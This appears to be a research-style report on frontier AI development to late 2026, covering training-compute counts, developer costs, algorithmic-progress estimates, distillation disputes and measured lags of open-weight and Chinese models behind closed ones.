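The latest itemised count, also from Epoch AI, lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. It stops in mid-2025, so it is consistent with the forecast of 45 by the end of that year but can't test that forecast or the one for 2026. The forecast for models above 10²⁶ FLOP implies about 17 new ones in 2026. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is a reason to doubt that figure, but Epoch AI projects that the total above 10²⁶ will pass 200 by 2030.

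Outsiders' estimates of training compute are also less certain than a count based on them suggests. Where a developer reveals too little, the analysts infer compute from exam scores. When they test this method on models whose compute they know, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They used it to estimate GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Mertens and colleagues used an estimate about 60 times higher. One of these figures is badly wrong, and only the higher one puts GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶ FLOP.

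The 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The other nine developers are Meta, xAI, Nvidia, the French start-up Mistral, the American start-up Inflection, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai. All 12 had reached a scale that only GPT-4 and a few other models had reached by the end of 2023, and a rule with a fixed threshold covers more developers every year.

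### Developers in the market

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, reports that the number of developers of commercial language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of active models rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The data come from a company that compares commercial models, so wider coverage may account for part of the fivefold increase in developers, but probably not all of it.

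The same brief calls the market "highly oligopolistic", which is compatible with the first description if most of the 47 are small or behind. The OECD's "AI Economic Frontier" helps to separate them. It consists of the models that no other model beats on quality at the same price. The number of developers with a model on it rose from two to eight over three years, and a model typically stays there only a few months before a better or cheaper one displaces it.

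Eight is still too many frontier developers in the sense used here, because a cheap model of middling quality can be on the economic frontier if it is the best at its price. The measure is good evidence that customers have choices, but poor evidence of how many firms could be first to build a dangerous capability.

Despite these numbers, the OECD expects the largest firms to gain strength from concentrated supplies of chips, data and skilled people, and from bundling AI with products that customers already use. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the brief cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

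### The price of staying there

The largest training run that Epoch AI has identified is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its estimated cost depends on the method. A run of that size would take about 470 million chip-hours under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed. At $1.95 per chip-hour, roughly what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid for cloud computing in 2024, it would cost around $900 million. Malik's *70 Years of AI* gives $388 million as the highest training cost in Epoch's database. Developers have disclosed too little about their newest models to determine whether any run has cost much more.

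Many companies and most sizeable governments could spend that much money once, but a single run is a small part of what a frontier developer pays for. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about half of it on serving customers. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer would also have to pay for failed attempts, the research that makes the final run worth doing, and the next model.

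OpenAI had total costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to accounts that reached the press, which Cape Fear Advisors discuss in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to anintent, citing TechCrunch.

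The documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing give the clearest current picture. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, an operating loss of $567 million, and $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion in arrangements where delivery is not assured, because they depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated.

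The claim that few firms could pay for frontier AI was mostly a forecast in 2018. It is now true by a wide margin, because the leading firms get money from customers as well as investors. According to Epoch AI (2026), the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

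New laboratories start far behind. FutureSearch's median forecast is that the American start-up Reflection AI will have 0.12 gigawatts of compute in 2028. OpenAI had five times that at the end of 2024. The forecast includes a chance of about 25% that a larger company will absorb Reflection's team before then.

### Who holds the top places

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the frontier developers as of December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models in November on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Google DeepMind has about as much compute as OpenAI, and in May Epoch AI judged it still plainly a contender, though behind the other two in programming and other multi-step tasks. A looser definition would add SpaceXAI and Meta for their resources, and perhaps the best Chinese laboratories for their results.

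Late entrants have found it easier to buy chips than to reach the frontier and stay there. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale, and pointed to xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. Of the three, only xAI is among the five largest users of compute. Its Grok 3 used more training compute than any other model with a numerical estimate in the mid-2025 list, and Grok 4 used slightly more than Grok 3. By 2026 xAI's parent was renting data centres with half its computers to Anthropic and Google, which may be sensible business but makes it unlikely that xAI was about to overtake them.

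Meta began with even greater advantages. It owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, offered researchers enormous pay to join its new laboratory, and promised them computing resources to match anyone's. In May 2026 it was still trying to catch up. Amazon also develops its own models, but its clearest role at the frontier is supplying compute. Its Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

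Chinese entrants such as the start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot are harder to place because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far. The paper's definition of a frontier developer would include a firm with modest resources if its models were globally competitive. Z.ai has a reasonable claim to meet that definition because its GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, though it trails the best closed models by some months.

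The premise was right that few firms would be able to afford the lead, and those few are pulling further ahead in money and chips. It was wrong where "few" meant the number of developers able to train a powerful model. Twelve developers had trained models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and the three leaders' budgets do not prevent others from doing the same.

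## How developers with less compute keep up

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the combined total for two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Z.ai and other Chinese firms keep releasing models that come close to the leaders'. Developers with less compute can invent more efficient methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on answers from the leaders' models. Epoch AI asks whether each of these helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that makes everyone twice as efficient does not narrow a tenfold gap in compute.

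Shared progress still eventually brings the leaders' present capabilities within a follower's budget, which is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. How long that takes depends on how fast the compute needed for those capabilities falls.

### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If reaching a certain exam score took 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 10²⁴ the next, progress was tenfold. This definition includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead.

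The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They counted only pretraining, not the later stages of training where much recent progress has happened. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year on updated data.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later training stages. For each of several score levels on an index that averages ten tests, Scher picked out the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The slope of each line is a yearly rate of progress. The median of those rates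 is 16-fold, and a weighted average of their logarithms gives 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

The higher number depends heavily on one score level, where Scher's line through six models released within seven months falls 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the same weighted average is about 25-fold. In the discussion under the full post, a critic blamed two other data points, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. Scher removed both and got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method was too sensitive to arbitrary choices. The two roughly agreed that a 13-fold fall over the next year was likely for one level of the index.

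Scher also differed from Ho and colleagues in measuring *catch-up*, which is how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less compute after someone has first shown it. Followers can learn from the leader's published results or train on its model's outputs, and the usual calculation ignores the compute that went into the leader's model. Progress *at the frontier* is the capability a leader would gain from better methods with the same compute. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for followers, but the tests may exaggerate it because developers sometimes tune new models to well-known tests. Reasoning models also reach a given score with less training by working longer on each question, which moves some of the cost from the developer to the user.

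Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. Epoch itself finds the tenfold figure hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate V3 would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Better data probably explains part of the gain. Another part may come from a few older inventions of the kind Davidson discusses, which help more in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

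For a follower with a tenth of the compute that a leader used, the estimates imply very different waits:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

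### What DeepSeek's figures cover

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and built R1, a reasoning model, on it a month later. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), V3 became famous for costing $5.6 million, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to develop and train their frontier models. The two amounts are not comparable, because the $5.6 million covers one training run and the larger amounts include development.

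DeepSeek calculated the figure in its technical report by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same top speed but slower connections between chips. Pretraining took about 96% of the hours, and the rest went to teaching the model to handle longer texts and a brief round of later training.

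The number of hours is believable. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert training compute to money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a developer achieves in practice. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an H800 peaks at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used. To finish in 2.788 million chip-hours, the chips had to average 22% of that peak. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for this kind of work, so DeepSeek did not need exceptional efficiency or a hidden cluster to train V3 in that many chip-hours.

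The figure omits most of the cost of being able to train such a model. DeepSeek said that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. The calculation uses a $2 rental price for the 2,048 chips, and owning a cluster of that size costs much more than renting it for the two months of the run.

Denain and Wu's findings give a rough idea of the missing experiments. They compared what three developers spent on research computing with the cost of the final runs behind their released models:

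| Developer | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If V3's training run was a similar share of DeepSeek's research computing, the company spent between $25 million and $58 million on research computing in total, which is still very little by American standards.

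DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. Headlines gave this as the cost of training R1, but anyone starting from nothing would also have to train V3, which brings the total to about $5.9 million, not counting experiments.

Several design choices saved compute. V3's mixture-of-experts design gives it some of the benefit of a huge model with the compute needed to run a medium-sized one. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which H800s process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. It also scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved over the slow connections. V3's attention mechanism, MLA, compresses the data the model stores about earlier text. MLA mainly saves memory, and according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, it recovered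 much of the quality that earlier memory-saving designs had lost.

### Panic, and whether V3 fitted the trend

Investors took R1 as evidence that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its market value. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Part of the shock was about price rather than training, since Epoch AI estimated that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. Investment in AI hardware soon recovered, as *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper's claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work is surely too strong, but R1 was much less useful than the headlines implied.

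Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days that V3 was in line with the expected fall in costs, and argued for keeping chip controls. Epoch AI later argued similarly that if efficiency improves several-fold a year, it is less surprising that a follower gets close within months using less compute, especially with help from distillation.

V3 was on trend only if the trend is near the fast end of the estimates. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was about seven and a half months older, scored 95.5. Epoch AI estimates that R1, including V3, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and speculatively estimates 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, assuming OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. A tenfold reduction in compute over seven and a half months is a rate of roughly 40-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range but four times its best guess. So unless the compute estimate for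 GPT-4o is too high, V3 was either unusually well engineered or benefited from other companies' models.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Yan, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum earlier that year that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency (*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, Fortune, 2026).

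Moonshot then scaled up anyway. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes its reasoning. Open-weight developers had learned a lot about reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer, but most of their models had stayed at around a trillion parameters. If they all kept applying similar post-training to models of similar size, open models would converge with one another while the best closed models moved further ahead. Moonshot decided it also had to train a larger base model.

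*Kimi K2* (2025), the report on the previous model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule, that is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than V3. K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot used the same number of tokens again, pretraining K3 took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times as much as K2. At V3's cost per operation, that would cost about $16 million. Denain and Wu's wider range of assumptions about prices and utilisation gives $12 million to $54 million. More tokens would raise the cost in proportion, and reinforcement learning would add to it. Moonshot created 51.2 million temporary virtual computers for K3's practice tasks and tests.

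Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says that the new design and better training recipes gave about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. The two models came out a year apart, so this is close to the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining. The design changes attack different kinds of waste:

- Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples the work. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, a cheaper mechanism keeps a fixed-size running summary instead, and the work grows only in proportion to the text.
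- Each layer can also retrieve information from much earlier layers, rather than relying on what the layer just below passes up. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the gain in training efficiency from this change at about 25%.
- K3 contains 896 small expert networks and sends each token to only 16 of them.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and according to the *GLM-5.3* model card, every gain came from later training. Its score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 46.2 to 66.9. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, it rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai says cyber capability developed faster than it had expected. A developer that already has a good base model can therefore make it much better at a dangerous skill without another big pretraining run.

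*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for the series, describes pretraining the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens. If GLM-5 used 40 billion parameters per token, as GLM-5.3 does, its pretraining took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

Training near the frontier is becoming more expensive for Chinese firms too, though from a very low base. A final training run probably still costs tens of millions of dollars, less than a tenth of the roughly $500 million OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024. Supporting a laboratory that can plan such a run costs hundreds of millions a year. Firms also need chips to serve a good model to users. After K3's launch, Moonshot ran out of compute and had to stop taking new subscribers. K3 costs more to use than other Chinese models but much less than its American rivals.

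### Copying methods and hiring people

Open-weight developers publish much of what they learn, and others use it. K3 has a version of DeepSeek's MLA in its remaining attention layers and an improved version of DeepSeek's way of spreading work among experts. The South Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) follows DeepSeek's V3 even more closely. It has the same number of layers, the same width and the same arrangement of experts, and its developers cite Kimi K2 for their choice of 64 attention heads. They budgeted about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to roughly two million H100-hours, which is fewer than DeepSeek used for V3. This government-backed project shows that published methods can help a newcomer plan a model with about the same design and training compute as one another developer released twenty months earlier.

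Copying a closed laboratory's work is harder but often possible, because knowing that something works helps a lot. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program. Within seven months of its debut, and before DeepMind had published the full method, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the training compute. Several laboratories likewise produced reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI has heard informally that Anthropic did so internally in about two weeks.

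Neither example gives firms with little compute much of an edge over those with more. Leaders can read open papers too, and gain as much from DeepSeek's inventions as Moonshot does. A follower that understands a new method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader continues to advance. Followers also still need to run experiments. Denain and Wu expected them to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, since leaders had already found out what works. MiniMax fits that prediction only because of its video models; without them, its share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's.

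The leading firms probably have an advantage in talent, since they can pay more and have the compute to test whether an idea still works in a large run. By Epoch AI's figures, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Scarcity may push researchers at smaller firms towards bold ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has had several good ones. But OpenAI and Google also produced many of the biggest advances of the past decade, including the modern Transformer-based language model and the reasoning model. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect compute-poor laboratories to innovate much faster than those two firms.

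### Distillation

Distillation is the one method that inherently favours followers, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. In the original version, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities, but they can send the teacher many questions, discard the bad answers and train the student on the rest. The answers are useful because each is a worked example of a skill that the teacher's developer spent heavily to create.

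DeepSeek did this openly with its own model. It collected about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, perhaps four billion tokens in all, and used them to train several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama. Epoch AI lists the results for the Qwen students on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
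|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student does well on MATH, but GPQA scores fall quickly as the students get smaller. Estimates of the compute saved also vary widely, from several-fold on GPQA to factors of hundreds or more on MATH. Alibaba had already pretrained these students on trillions of tokens, so distillation added reasoning to capable models and did not replace the expensive pretraining.

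There is less evidence on broader abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but such small models do noticeably worse when they have to recall many facts. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" without closing it.

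OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid for anyone building a competitor. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing the same with Claude, and attributed the most exchanges, more than 13 million, to MiniMax. Google has reported a similar attempt, in which one actor allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times, according to Fast Company Middle East.

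DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in V3's training data contained text from those models. Both statements could be true, which makes the dispute over R1 hard to settle from outside. The testing firm Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could come from deliberate distillation or from the many Claude conversations on the web. Other researchers compare the phrases that models overuse. Based on that evidence, DeepSeek seems to have switched from learning from OpenAI's outputs to learning from Gemini's, but people have also suggested that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

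No public experiment has compared one of the accused firms' models with a version trained without the disputed data, so how much that data contributed to their success remains a guess. In MiniMax's case, the volume was large enough to matter. At 10,000 tokens an exchange, 10 million exchanges would supply 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used for its student models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. But he also points out that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. K3's report is consistent with this. Moonshot trained nine specialist teacher models of its own and distilled them into a single model, using the same technique without a rival's data.

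Chinese models have also become a source of training data for American ones. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

### Matching the frontier and setting it

Developers can match last year's frontier models for much less than the leaders spend, but advancing the frontier is expensive. People who cite DeepSeek as proof that frontier AI is cheap usually conflate the two. DeepSeek's V3 doesn't show that advancing the frontier is cheap, because it equalled a model that OpenAI had released months before.

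The first firm to develop a capability pays for the ideas that fail and has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI's figures show Anthropic spending about 90 times as much on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026 as in 2023, when it spent $433 million, although much of the money pays for serving customers. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, can't replace this spending. It lowers the cost of reproducing existing capabilities but gives little help in surpassing the original model. A developer with less compute could take the lead only by inventing a better method. Epoch AI doesn't rule this out, because early reasoning models, though discovered by OpenAI rather than a compute-poor developer, were roughly ten times as efficient on some tests.

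A developer that wants to keep up with the leaders has to spend more on each new training run. If the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and the compute needed for any fixed capability falls tenfold, a follower that stays exactly one year behind needs only a fortieth of the leaders' current compute. But because the leaders keep advancing, its own runs must also grow fourfold a year. Training compute likely increased a little over threefold from Kimi K2 to K3, which is close to that. With chips getting 1.4 times cheaper each year, a developer that spends $20 million on a catch-up run this year would need about $57 million next year and $160 million the year after.

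## How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

The safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value once someone releases the weights of an equally capable model, so governments want to know how long that takes. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and ten months. They differ because researchers tested different skills and measured the lag from different starting and ending points.

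### Counting the days

The usual measure of an open-weight model's lag is the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this measure to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

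The lag grows by a day every day and shrinks only when someone releases a better open-weight model, so release-day figures show it at its smallest. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. If no better open-weight model appeared between the two, the lag had reached 194 days by the day before K3.1 Pro's release.

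The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Raschka counts to the day the weights came out, but counting to the launch would make K3's lag 84 days.

All these figures describe past lags. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro, and no open-weight model had matched it. A government preparing for Fable 5.2's abilities to spread needs to know how long that will take, and past lags are only a guide.

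### Results on general tests

Epoch AI has measured the lag twice on its capabilities index. In October 2025, it reported an average of three months, or about seven points. Edwards and Emberson (2026) reported four months and eight points in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The increase may mean little, since the first average covers almost three years and the second only about five months.

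The eight-point gap is also hard to reconcile with a four-month lag. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress. Edwards and Emberson compare the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is probably near the low end of what the index supports.

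Individual scores are also uncertain. In the data that Epoch AI published with the May estimate, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But K2.6's plausible range runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, it would be roughly level with GPT-5, then more than eight months old, and at the top it would have beaten every closed model then available. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because some of the error affects all models alike, but a one-month difference between two estimates is well within it.

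The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates longer lags. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

### Tuning to public tests

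Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark. Developers may train on them by accident, or deliberately create practice tasks that closely resemble them. Either way, the model's score rises more than its usefulness does. Private tests reduce the problem because developers don't have the questions.

A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. It measured the time between the first closed model passing a score threshold and the first open-weight model passing the same one. The thresholds were five percentage points apart on most tests, and the comparison produced about 110 measurements in total.

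Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Yet on a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Opus 4.8. Tuning for public tests may explain this, but scores that close to 100% also leave little room for a better model to show its advantage.

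Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes the models perform worse. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which may have raised its models' scores. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. Its private test still showed a wide gap, so the 4-to-6-month figure from public tests probably understates the gap for real work.

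### Cyber capability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.
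- In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such networks and none has defenders trying to stop the attack. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

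AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, so its comparison doesn't account for a large difference in price. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, though extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed.

In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index. The index combines roughly fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build a working attack from a software flaw.

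How far Kimi K3 trails the best closed models depends on the skill being tested. It came first in a test of building web interfaces, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it beat Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the best closed models. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome, K3 never built an attack that let it run arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best public models.

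These are the main estimates of how far open-weight models trail:

| Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Several subjects, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
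| CAISI, July 2026 | Several subjects, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

### Closed models that nobody has released

Each of these lags starts when the public, or at least an outside tester, first gets access to a closed model, but the developer has it earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5.

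Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, 175 days after Fable 5, whose score it roughly matched. If Anthropic had a model that good in mid-February, the lag between the capability existing and anyone being able to download an equivalent was about 289 days.

The right way to measure the lag depends on what the figure is for. A hospital that wants to fix its software before attackers get better tools can start only once it has access to a strong closed model, so it should count from that date. A regulator working inside the laboratories could start months sooner. Anyone estimating the leaders' research lead should compare the dates when each side finished training, because followers also hold models for a while before releasing them.

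### Whether the gap is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide AI's history into early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. This took 8.5 months for reasoning, from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek R1, and 4.8 months for agents, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

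Three eras are very few to base a trend on, and the result depends on which models represent them. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, and open-weight models took six months to match it. If GPT-5.2 represents its era, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The choice of tests matters just as much. On Raschka's index, the original R1 matched o1-preview after only 130 days, about half the catch-up time on Cloutier and colleagues' tests.

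AISI also found that the gap in cyber capability was narrowing. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months in its internal tests. But in the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Both findings could be right if open-weight developers have concentrated on programming and cyber skills and fallen behind elsewhere. The evidence supports a lag of several months since early 2025 but is too limited to show a steady trend in either direction.

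How the gap changes next may depend on a jump that closed models made in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

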